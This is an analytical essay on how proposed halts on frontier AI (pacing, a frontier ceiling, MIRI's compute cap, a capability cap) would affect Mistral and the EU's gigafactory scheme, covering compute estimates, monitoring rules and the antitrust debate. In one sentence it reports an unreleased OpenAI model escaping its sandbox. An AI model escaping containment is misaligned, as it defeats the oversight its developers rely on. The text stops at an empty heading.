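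These figures predate Large 4, but comparison with other models allows a rough guess. Large 4 matches GLM-5.3 at coding but trails the best Chinese models overall, so its capability probably lies between GLM-5.2, which scored 152 in June, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 157 in July. American models reached those levels between November 2025 and March 2026. If so, Large 4 arrived seven to eleven months behind the public frontier, a marked improvement from sixteen, but would still be 17 to 22 points below the leading models of November. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in 2026 at 8 points, or four months, and compares it to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

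Mensch is more optimistic. On French radio on 8 October, he said Mistral was only "a few months" from catching up with the American giants, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He expected large gains in mathematics in particular, because Mistral had trained Large 4 with much more computation and the model could work on a problem for hours.

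He could mean that Mistral will soon reach the level the Americans had in October. That is believable, though the lag above suggests something closer to a year than to a few months. Drawing level with them is much harder, because they keep moving:

required pace = frontier's pace + gap ÷ time allowed

Mistral would have to improve by 48 points a year (14 + 17 ÷ 0.5) to close a 17-point gap in six months while the frontier rises by 14 points a year. It gained about 7 points in a year between Medium 3 and Medium 3.5. Even the jump to Large 4, if the guess above is right, is a pace of only 20 to 35 points a year. Mensch had also just launched a product, which gave him a reason to be optimistic.

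The index covers only models that Epoch can test, so it leaves out American companies' unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in the summer. An unreleased model does not compete for Mistral's customers, but its developer can use it to help build the next one, so the research gap is probably wider than the gap between released models. A general index can also understate a model's strength at particular tasks. A French bank that wants a coding assistant it can run on its own machines may find Large 4 close enough to the American models.

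### Other European developers

No other European company trains general-purpose language models on Mistral's scale. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, is well known for image generation, where Europe is competitive, and DeepL concentrates on translation. Their products are specialized, so a halt aimed at general-purpose frontier models might never affect either company directly.

Little public money has gone to training models, as distinct from building data centres. The EU supports OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities, companies and computing centres that began work in 2025 on open models for European languages. Its budget was €37.4 million, a little over 1 percent of what Mistral raised in September. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which includes a "grand challenge" for frontier models, is still a proposal. For now, if a halt interrupted European work at or near the frontier, most of that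 work would be Mistral's.

### How the gigafactory scheme works

Computing is where the EU has put its largest sums. The buyer is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, in at least seven member states. "Gigafactory" suggests a public works project, but the scheme is closer to a long-term order from a large customer:

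1. Regulation 2026/150, which the EU adopted at the beginning of the year, gave it two ways to support a gigafactory. It could pay part of the construction cost, or promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. The tender uses the promise to buy.
2. Companies, investors and public bodies form a consortium and propose a site. The Commission expects each one to cost at least €4–5 billion.
3. EuroHPC JU's governing board chooses the winners with the help of independent experts.
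4. The winning consortium raises the money, builds the data centre and owns it.
5. Once the data centre is running, the EU and the participating states buy a share of its computing time. Earlier guidance from EuroHPC JU spread the payments over five years, the usual working life of such equipment.
6. The consortium sells the rest of the time to anyone it can find.

According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU will commit no more than 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must at least match it. A site with €3 billion of equipment would get up to €510 million from the EU and at least as much from the states. The consortium must first raise the whole €3 billion, plus the cost of the building, but it can show its lenders that it has a guaranteed customer.

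The headline sums add these promises together. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* puts public funding at more than €10 billion and private investment at another €20 billion. The EU's half of the public money is €5 billion, but only €1 billion of that comes from the current budget. The other €4 billion depends on the post-2027 EU budget, which governments have yet to adopt. At the full 17 percent, €1 billion supports about €5.9 billion of equipment, or less than €1 billion a site if seven sites share it equally. The whole €5 billion would support about €29 billion. The next budget will therefore largely determine whether Europe gets seven gigafactories or seven much smaller data centres.

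EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each site to have at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful European AI factories, the existing public centres that give companies and researchers access to AI computing. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that is Europe's largest, has about 24,000, so the minimum is roughly 72,000 to 96,000. The Commission spoke of around 100,000 when it announced the idea in 2025. Mistral trained Large 4 on about a twentieth of that number. A developer that could book most of a gigafactory for several months could train a much larger model than any European company has attempted. The scheme makes such a booking less likely, because it promises access to researchers, public bodies and small companies.

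The chips will be American, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. Some of the customers may also be American. The tender restricts which foreign companies can join a consortium, but it lets the big American cloud providers sign up as anchor customers, and the services they run at a gigafactory may fall outside its sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable are the ones Europe wants to depend on less. Bidders must at least show how they would widen their customer base over time.

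### A slipping timetable

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December because nobody had bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence that companies aren't interested, because they tend to submit large bids at the last moment.

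On 5 November EuroHPC JU delayed part of the tender again. It kept the 3 December deadline for one of the two lots but moved the other to 4 February 2027, so that member states could complete their budget procedures and commit the matching funds the scheme needs.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) set out a plan to choose the winners in early 2027 and have them operating within 18 months. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target. Because the deadline for the delayed lot is now twelve weeks later, its sites will probably not start operating before autumn 2028. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will be about 25 points higher by then.

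### The gap in computing capacity

Mistral plans to expand its computing capacity without waiting for the gigafactories. It aims to have 200 megawatts by 2027, according to *Mistral Large 4* (ten Houten, 2026), and up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to its own *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. Developers now measure data centres by electrical power because it limits how many chips they can run. A current chip draws roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, so 200 megawatts can power about 100,000 chips, the size of one gigafactory, and 1 gigawatt can power about 500,000.

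Based on the Commission's estimate of gigafactory costs, a gigawatt would cost at least €20–25 billion, seven or eight times what Mistral raised in September. To bridge the difference, Mistral is asking large companies to make multi-year commitments to buy "European Compute Units", which they can spend on any of its computing services. These commitments make it possible to borrow and build, as governments' purchase commitments do in the gigafactory tender. Mistral will also use its data centres to host other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from China.

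These numbers are large for Europe, but in October 2025 Anthropic announced that a single agreement with Google would bring it well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. Mistral hopes to reach that level four years later, and the seven gigafactories together would need only about 1 to 1.4 gigawatts.

The best public count for whole regions is older. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and 15 percent in China, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else, including Europe. Companies do not have to disclose what they own, so the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Much more has been built since, and the proportions are more reliable than any total.

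Supercomputer rankings make Europe look stronger in AI than it is. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) puts JUPITER among the world's ten most powerful systems, and a second machine of that class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027. But the ranking it cites, the TOP500, scores machines on the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulation needs, whereas AI training uses faster, less precise arithmetic. Owners also have to enter their machines to be ranked, and AI companies mostly don't.

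The location of AI chips is an imperfect guide to who benefits from them. An American cloud company's data centre in Ireland adds to European capacity without giving European developers any right to use it, and Mistral can rent chips abroad. Chip counts also leave out how well developers use the chips, as the Chinese companies' progress under export controls shows.

### The gap in spending

The gap is widest in funding. The biggest American technology companies planned to spend up to $320 billion on AI in 2025, and their plans for 2026 were larger. The gigafactory scheme is intended to raise a little over €30 billion from all sources over several years. Even if European consortia spent it all in one year, that would be about a ninth of the American figure for 2025. Among developers, OpenAI was reportedly seeking $30 billion in September, roughly nine times Mistral's record round.

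The comparison exaggerates the gap in frontier research. The American total includes data centres, some of them in Europe, that serve ordinary cloud customers, run existing models and place advertisements. Some of the planned spending may also never happen, in America or in Europe. Capability does not rise in proportion to spending either, since a follower can copy published methods and distil better models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within about 5 points of the best American model available in July, on a budget that was surely far below OpenAI's.

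As a follower, Mistral has the same opportunities, and it seems to have begun using them with Large 4. But the Chinese companies are still ahead of it, so American spending cannot fully explain Europe's lag. Europe also has few teams that have trained very large models. Mistral's science staff has grown from three people to about 300. If a halt kept them from working on larger models for several years, more money afterwards would not immediately make up for the experience they had missed.

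## Which kinds of halt would stop European developers

A halt would stop Mistral from training larger models only if its limit were at or below what Mistral has already built, or if it banned the research Mistral needs to go further. That depends on the halt's design. Pacing rules could apply only to the companies now in the lead. A ceiling at today's frontier would forbid models more capable than the best existing one. A low compute cap would forbid training runs above an amount of compute that Mistral has already exceeded. A capability cap would forbid any model that scores above a set level on tests.

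| What a European developer might want to do | Pacing for the leaders only | Ceiling at today's frontier | Low compute cap | Capability cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a larger successor to Mistral Large 4 | Yes | Yes, up to the ceiling | No | Yes, until a test shows it is over the cap |
| Keep improving Large 4 | Yes | Yes, up to the ceiling | Only slightly | Yes, until a test shows it is over the cap |
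| Train small or specialised models | Yes | Yes | Yes, often with permission | Yes, unless they pass a test for dangerous skills |
| Look for better general training methods | Yes | Only if the research rules allow catching up | No, if research limits come with it | Yes, unless separate rules ban it |
| Run existing models for customers | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly in monitored data centres | Yes, if they are below the cap |

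The ceiling and the low compute cap have opposite effects on Mistral because of a simple subtraction:

room to improve = limit − level already reached

A limit set at the level of the best American model would stop that model's developer from building anything more advanced, but Mistral could keep improving its models until they reached the same level. If the limit were below the level of Mistral's current model, neither company could improve on the models it already has.

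### Pacing that binds only the leading firms

So far, pacing has applied only to companies that chose it, such as Anthropic with its 14-day wait. If a law imposed similar duties only on frontier companies, Mistral could still train any model it could afford, and a gigafactory could still rent its chips to any European developer.

A gigafactory might still lose some business. American cloud companies that sign up as anchor customers could keep operational control of the capacity they book, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a preliminary briefing for bidders. If the pacing rules applied to a company wherever it trained, an American developer would face the same limits on training in Spain as in Texas, though it could still run its existing models in Spain.

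Whether a halt would cover Mistral depends largely on how the rules define a leading firm. A list of named companies would exempt Mistral until someone added it, while a capability test would include it as soon as it caught up. Amodei's plan refers to frontier companies in democratic countries, which could already include Mistral.

People who want a halt because they fear superintelligence have a reason to oppose any exemption for followers. In the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. That developer could well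 be European. The argument applies less to pacing, because leaders who slow down still advance, but it suggests that Mistral's exemption would come under pressure just as Mistral became competitive.

### A ceiling at today's frontier

Mistral's Large 4 is probably 17 to 22 points below the best American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A ceiling at the level of those models would therefore let Mistral improve by more than the frontier has typically gained in a year. Mistral could train the larger models it has planned, and it would have good use for a gigafactory, since getting close to the ceiling takes much bigger training runs than it has done so far.

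Two details could take that room away. The first is which models define the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models stronger than their public ones. If negotiators set the ceiling by the public models, they would also have to decide whether the companies could keep using the stronger ones internally.

A halt on research would also hold back European developers. The leading companies keep many of their training methods secret, so Mistral would have to rediscover them. If a ban on finding better ways to train general-purpose models made no exception for methods the leaders already know, Mistral would remain below the capability limit even though it was formally allowed to reach it. Negotiators could permit research that only reproduces what the leaders can already do. Inspectors would struggle to enforce this distinction, because the same discovery might bring Mistral level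 with Anthropic and take Anthropic past the limit.

### A low compute cap: the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft sets low limits on the FLOP in each training run:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and give officials supervised access to the code and the training data. Inspectors from the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The developer may use only methods on an approved list.
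- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- A model that existed before the agreement may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

The draft counts the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot get under a limit just by using lower-precision arithmetic.

Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ as a cautious threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times as much compute for its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the threshold. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent. Its limits forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, but under the draft companies could go on running their existing models, and they concede that nobody could stop the use of open-weight models.

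Under the chip rules, any connected group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip first sold in 2022) would have to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a group would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so secret training would be slow. Owners would keep their chips, and big data centres could stay where they are. Monitoring could include resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

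These rules would also affect European customers who run their own copies of Mistral's models. Large 4's parameters take up roughly 2,100 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the draft's memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, so a bank that ran the model at that precision would need a monitored facility. A version compressed to 8 bits would take about 1,050 gigabytes, which is just below the limit but leaves little memory for processing requests.

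The draft restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Officials would decide which restricted projects may continue under supervision and which must stop. The draft leaves work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling or industrial automation, unrestricted and encourages it. The agreement's technical body could allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as self-driving cars or medicine.

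Without the research limits, a compute cap would hold Mistral back only for a while. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit could achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is probably more than Mistral used to train Large 4. The draft therefore limits research as well as chips. The research limits would put part of the daily work of Mistral's 300 or so scientists under supervision or stop it.

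The draft's chip rules also matter to Europe, because ASML's business depends on advances in chip manufacturing and the gigafactory briefing encourages bidders to consider European chips for the second phase of each site. The draft might allow a European AI chip that only matched Nvidia's, but it would restrict a better one.

### How much computation Mistral Large 4 took

Nobody outside Mistral knows exactly how much computation the company used to train Large 4, because it has not published the number of training tokens. Two rough methods of estimating the amount give different answers.

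One estimate of the training compute starts from the hardware. Two months of training at 10¹⁵ useful operations per chip per second comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whether Mistral used the 4,000 chips that Franzen reports or the 3,800 in its own announcement.

The other uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the 49 billion parameters that are active for each token:

6 × 49 × 10⁹ × number of tokens

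Mistral would have needed about 68 trillion tokens to reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of large open-weight models in 2025 typically used between 15 and 40 trillion, which would put Large 4 between 4 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Perhaps Mistral's chips were idle more often than the first method assumes, or spent part of the two months on reinforcement learning, where much of the time is spent generating attempts for a grader to score.

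A sensible range is therefore 4 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the lowest figure is four times the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Mistral had almost certainly crossed that limit before with Large 3, which it trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. These chips calculate about as fast as H100s, and at 40 percent of capacity they would have reached the limit in ten days.

### How quickly a gigafactory would reach each limit

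The briefing for bidders measures gigafactories in H100-equivalents, the same unit as the draft agreement. It sets a minimum of 75,000 at full size for the smaller class of site and 100,000 for the larger one. One H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, or close to 10¹⁵. Training rarely uses more than about 40 percent of that, so a 100,000-chip site delivers:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

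At this rate, the site would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours, and 10²⁵ FLOP in just under three days. A 75,000-chip site would take a third longer. The sites will open with fewer chips, at least 25,000 or 40,000 in the first phase.

| Training computation | What it triggers or represents | Tokens for a model like Large 4 | Mistral's 3,800 chips | First phase, 25,000 H100-equivalents | Full site, 100,000 H100-equivalents |
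|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft: new training needs approval above this | 34 billion | 44 minutes | 17 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI draft: limit on further training of old models | 340 billion | 7 hours | 3 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft: limit on new models | 3.4 trillion | 3 days | 28 hours | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act: extra duties above this | 34 trillion | 30 days | 12 days | 3 days |
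| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Upper estimate for Large 4 | 68 trillion | 2 months | 23 days | 6 days |

Under the draft, Mistral could sell and run Large 4 indefinitely but could hardly improve it. After the October preview, Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, which raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, from 28 to 41 percent. The company has not disclosed how many chips this took. The 10²³ limit would have allowed it to run only about 55 of its 3,800 chips at full capacity for those three weeks, so the draft would very probably have forbidden this training.

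Adapting Large 4 to a customer's needs would be much easier. The limit of 10²³ FLOP for this work is enough to train it on 340 billion tokens, far more text than most companies own. Mistral could also keep making small models with the inspectors' approval. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just within the higher limit for new models. So Mistral could keep much of its business under the draft, but could no longer build large models.

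### The EU's own line at 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU already has a rule based on training computation. Under the AI Act, its main AI law, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, meaning that its failures could harm large parts of society or the economy. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

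A company that crosses this line can keep training, even at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, so long as it meets the duties. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model on the market that proves dangerous, but this power does not cap the size of a training run. Large 4 may be on either side of the line, since the estimates of its training compute range from less than 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Act shows that European regulators can accept FLOP as a measure and ask companies to count them, but not that Europe would accept a ban based on the count. If negotiators borrowed the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for a halt, Mistral could train another model roughly as large as Large 4, but not a much larger one. Its gigafactory plans would then make little sense for training, though this limit, ten times higher than MIRI's, would still allow a useful European model.

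### A capability cap

A capability cap does not limit computation, so Mistral could book a whole gigafactory for months if the resulting model stayed within the agreed level. Capability is in principle the fairest measure of what a halt is meant to control, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to use it. They use FLOP instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

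The difficulty would make large European projects riskier to finance. A regulator could test a model during training and order the developer to stop when the model passed the cap, but by then the developer would have spent most of the money. At the price in the MIRI draft, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. Spread over the five years that EuroHPC JU expects such equipment to last, that is about $50 million a month, excluding electricity and buildings. Mistral could survive losing a month's work at that price. It could reduce the risk by testing at regular intervals and stopping early, though its model would then end up somewhat below the cap.

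Whether a cap would stop a developer depends as much on the test it uses as on the level it sets. Mistral could have made its October improvements without getting any closer to OpenAI's perplexity limits, which largely don't account for reinforcement learning.

A cap on dangerous skills might stop Mistral much sooner than a cap on general ability. Its Large 4 model is in the middle of the field on general tests, but at launch Mistral ranked it among the world's top five on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests how well models find and fix software flaws. It ranks that high partly because closed models refuse the tasks. To compare what the models can do, a regulator would have to test them all with refusals switched off, and Large 4 might then rank lower.

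Open-weight models are also harder to safeguard. Mistral reports that Large 4 rejects 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, but Maier points out that anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away. Amodei favours a condition that safeguards match a model's abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI can meet it by keeping their models on their own servers and monitoring how customers use them, but Mistral cannot do this for copies it has given away. A capability cap with exceptions for good safeguards could therefore push Mistral towards closed models, and European customers would lose the independence they get from holding the weights.

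### What would be left for the gigafactories

The case for building gigafactories depends heavily on the type of halt. Under a ceiling at today's frontier, they would be more useful than anything Europe has now. Mistral's present cluster would take about ten months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, while a 100,000-chip site would take 29 days. A capability cap would preserve this speed advantage for any model below the cap.

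Under MIRI's low cap, a site as large as the gigafactory would be almost pointless for training. A thousand H100-equivalents, 1 percent of the site, could train the largest permitted model in 29 days. Even if many companies trained their own specialised models there, they would be unlikely to use the rest.

Running models could fill it. The briefing describes gigafactories as places to train AI and also to run it, and it asks bidders to offer public users ready-made services for both. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or roughly 10¹¹ operations a token for Large 4. Chips run models less efficiently than they train them. If only 10 percent of their capacity did useful work, a 100,000-chip site could produce or read:

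100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ 10¹¹ = 10⁸ tokens a second

That is nearly 9 trillion tokens a day, or about 19,000 for every person in the EU. It would be ample for a public chatbot. Coding agents need far more, because they use millions of tokens on a single task. If each task took 5 million tokens, the site could handle about 1.7 million tasks a day, and European companies might well want to buy that many.

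A gigafactory that only ran models would not need everything the EU is asking for, because training requires very fast connections between chips, while models can run on slower ones. The draft would let officials restrict the connections so that a site could run models but not train large ones. If the restrictions came after construction, the owners would have paid for a network they could no longer fully use. Consortia that expected such a halt could save money by building sites only to run models, but they would be poorly prepared to train large ones if the halt ended.

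The draft's inspections would also be hard to reconcile with the EU's conditions for its gigafactories. EuroHPC JU told bidders that the sites must be protected from extraterritorial interference and that their core operations must remain under EU or national jurisdiction. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve a training run there. The draft also allows for chips that the agreement's US–Chinese governing council could disable remotely. European governments could make this lawful by ratifying the agreement, but they would be accepting a degree of foreign control that the gigafactories are supposed to prevent.

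A future agreement may limit even the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues left such use unrestricted because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warn that models capable of automating AI research would need controls on use as well as training. AI systems already do part of that research, so negotiators starting today might restrict the use of the strongest American models. Large 4 would be a less likely target because it is weaker, but its weights are already public, so inspectors could control only the large sites that run it.

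## The argument that a halt would lock in American dominance

Under the low compute cap in MIRI's draft, an American company could go on selling a model that Mistral could not legally match. European developers fear something similar from American plans to slow AI down. Their case is the lock-in argument, the claim that a halt would preserve the lead of the American firms now ahead:

1. American firms are ahead of European ones.
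2. A halt would keep followers from reaching the leaders' level.
3. The lead would keep its commercial value for as long as the halt lasted.
4. Whoever holds the lead sets the prices and terms on which others use AI.
5. A halt therefore conflicts with European sovereignty.

European executives mostly made this argument in a sentence or two. They were responding in September 2026 to Amodei's call for pacing, a weaker measure than a halt, under which companies would keep training new models.

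### What European companies and academics said

Mensch was already making the charge in June, just after Amodei proposed mandatory tests for powerful models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. On the same day, franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported that Mensch accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "marketing of fear" and of wanting regulation to solidify monopolies and stop competitors from catching up.

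In a post on X two days after Amodei's September essay, Mensch urged companies not to slow down in building their own models and systems, and said that no apocalypse would follow. On 15 September, the day OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced that they were working on a body to oversee AI risks, Mistral issued a statement accusing some incumbents of "using this moment to consolidate their market position" by pushing for regulation that would favour them. AFP's *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'* (2026) quotes both the post and the statement.

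Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) collected other reactions for Reuters in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*. Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy software company Proton, called the American companies' moves "totally self-serving" and thought they wanted to keep customers dependent on their services. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Black Forest Labs, warned that enforcing a gap between big labs and new entrants through "arbitrary thresholds" would discourage open innovation at or near the frontier. Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association, considered the debate irrelevant to European firms because they first had to catch up. Some European ministers made similar charges.

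Auphan's complaint is about motive, which is hard to test. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, objected more specifically that under Amodei's proposals a few large companies would decide what counts as dangerous, choose the inspectors and demand an exemption from competition law. He called the proposals "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of the rules or officials that are supposed to restrain it. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries tend to acquire regulation and have it designed mainly for their own benefit.

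That was a fair description of the September plan, or at least of the part that companies would carry out before any law. Karpf makes the complaint about inspectors more concrete by asking who would pay the evaluators embedded in Anthropic. If the company's own funders paid them well, they would not be independent. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work inside banks because the government requires it. Amodei's November essay meets part of this criticism, since under its plan government agencies or third parties they license would do the testing. But officials would still depend on a few companies for much of their knowledge of how frontier models work.

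Clément Delangue, chief executive of the French-American company Hugging Face, took a position between Amodei and Mensch. He wrote that it was time to accelerate, but endorsed independent evaluators inside AI companies. These positions are compatible because an evaluator can report what a company is doing without limiting what it may build. Such reports on the leading companies would also give European customers and governments information they now lack.

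Mensch went further in a CNBC interview on 29 September, calling the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", according to *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model a day earlier because it did not meet the company's safety standards, but Mistral had no plans to slow down.

### How safety rules can protect a leader

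Economists call the behaviour these critics suspect "raising rivals' costs", which Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in a 1983 paper of that title. A company that cuts its prices to drive out a competitor loses money now and may never recover it. Raising the competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, because the competitor then has to charge more or sell less. A compulsory product standard can raise competitors' costs in this way if the leading company already meets it.

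The leader usually bears some of the cost too, so it gains only if its price can rise by more than its own costs:

leader's gain = number of customers × (rise in price − rise in its own cost per customer)

Suppose a new rule costs every AI developer €100 million a year. That is €1 per customer for a leader with 100 million customers and €20 per customer for a follower with 5 million. If the follower raises its price by €20, the leader may be able to raise its own by €5 without losing anyone. The leader would then collect an extra €500 million a year, a net gain of €400 million after the cost of the rule.

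Much of the cost of safety work is fixed, because testing a model for biological or cyber risks takes about the same effort whether the model has a million users or a hundred million. A programme costing €50 million would use 1.7 percent of the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September, but only about 0.2 percent of the $30 billion that OpenAI was seeking. According to Karpf, Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. If so, the rule would add little to Anthropic's costs. It might not add much to Mistral's either, because the AI Act already requires similar work on the largest models.

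Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and Amodei has asked them to. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, notes that he repeatedly stresses the need to reduce the burden on younger companies behind the frontier. An exemption would spare Mistral the expense for now, but a company that grows past the exemption's threshold would face the full cost just as it begins to compete with the leaders. This is the sensible part of Brooks's objection. A threshold that rose with the frontier, or duties that increased gradually, would reduce the problem.

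However, compliance costs alone would probably not let Anthropic charge much more. OpenAI and Google can also afford to comply, and competition from them limits Anthropic's prices far more than competition from Mistral does. The leading companies could gain as a group only if they stopped competing in some way. The proposed antitrust waiver therefore matters more to the lock-in argument than compliance costs do.

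### What an antitrust waiver would permit

Under a waiver, the leading companies could agree on safety standards and on how quickly to improve their models. They could write the standards around methods they already use, leaving companies outside the group to adapt. An agreement on pace would also free each company from the pressure to spend billions on a new model before the others do.

The consumers who sued four American AI companies on 18 September say that such an agreement already exists. They are seeking triple damages and a court order under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. They cite the public exchange between Amodei and Altman about a waiver, and they treat Amodei's request for one as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed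 a day after the exchange that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan notes that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses.

Those who make this argument do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not have to, because a sincere safety agreement can still be illegal under American law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the defense that competition itself was dangerous.

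The American antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an antitrust exemption. One cited "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Several preferred guidance from the authorities, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, arguing that the big developers had shown that their incentives do not protect the public. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions.

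Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. If Miller is right, they need a waiver mainly for limits on pace, the part most likely to protect their position. Amodei's reply is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so a joint limit may be the only kind that careful companies can accept. Would-be monopolists and worried developers are both likely to request a waiver, so the request is weak evidence of a company's motives.

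A halt imposed by law would avoid the cartel problem and need no antitrust waiver, because the companies would be obeying the government. It would still leave the question of who influenced the law. An American waiver would not bind the European Commission, which enforces the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition within the EU, including agreements among foreign companies.

### How far ahead the Americans are

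The first premise, that Europe trails the United States in frontier AI, is true. Mistral's newest model is probably 17 to 22 points behind the American leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*, describes Mistral as still trying to catch up with the frontier with the help of American technology.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Mensch himself. He told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that he expected Mistral's next generation of models to close the gap "very significantly". *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) ranks France third in the world for the power of its AI models since the release of Large 4. Third place, behind only the United States and China, is a real achievement, but the ranking gives little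 indication of how far behind France is.

Mensch's optimism is consistent with his suspicion of the Americans, because leaders have the most to gain from a freeze when a rival is about to catch them and little to gain when their lead is growing. But the companies closest to catching Anthropic are OpenAI and Google, followed by the Chinese developers. If Anthropic did want to freeze the ranking, Mistral would be a minor reason. AFP reports that several technology investors accused Anthropic of wanting the authorities to freeze a ranking that it leads, and its American competitors could make the same accusation.

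### Whether followers could still catch up

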